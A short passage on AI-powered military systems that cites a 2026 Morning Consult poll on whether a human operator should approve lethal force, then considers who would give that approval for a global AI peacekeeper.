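Americans agree more about human control. In March 2026, Morning Consult asked 2,200 adults whether a human operator should have to approve lethal force before an AI-powered military system can kill a target. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), the advocacy group that published the poll, reported that 53% answered "definitely" and 20% "probably", while 12% were against. A system loyal to one state could easily follow that rule, with an officer of that state's army giving the approval. A global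 peacekeeper would also need an operator, and every government under its authority would want to know that person's nationality.
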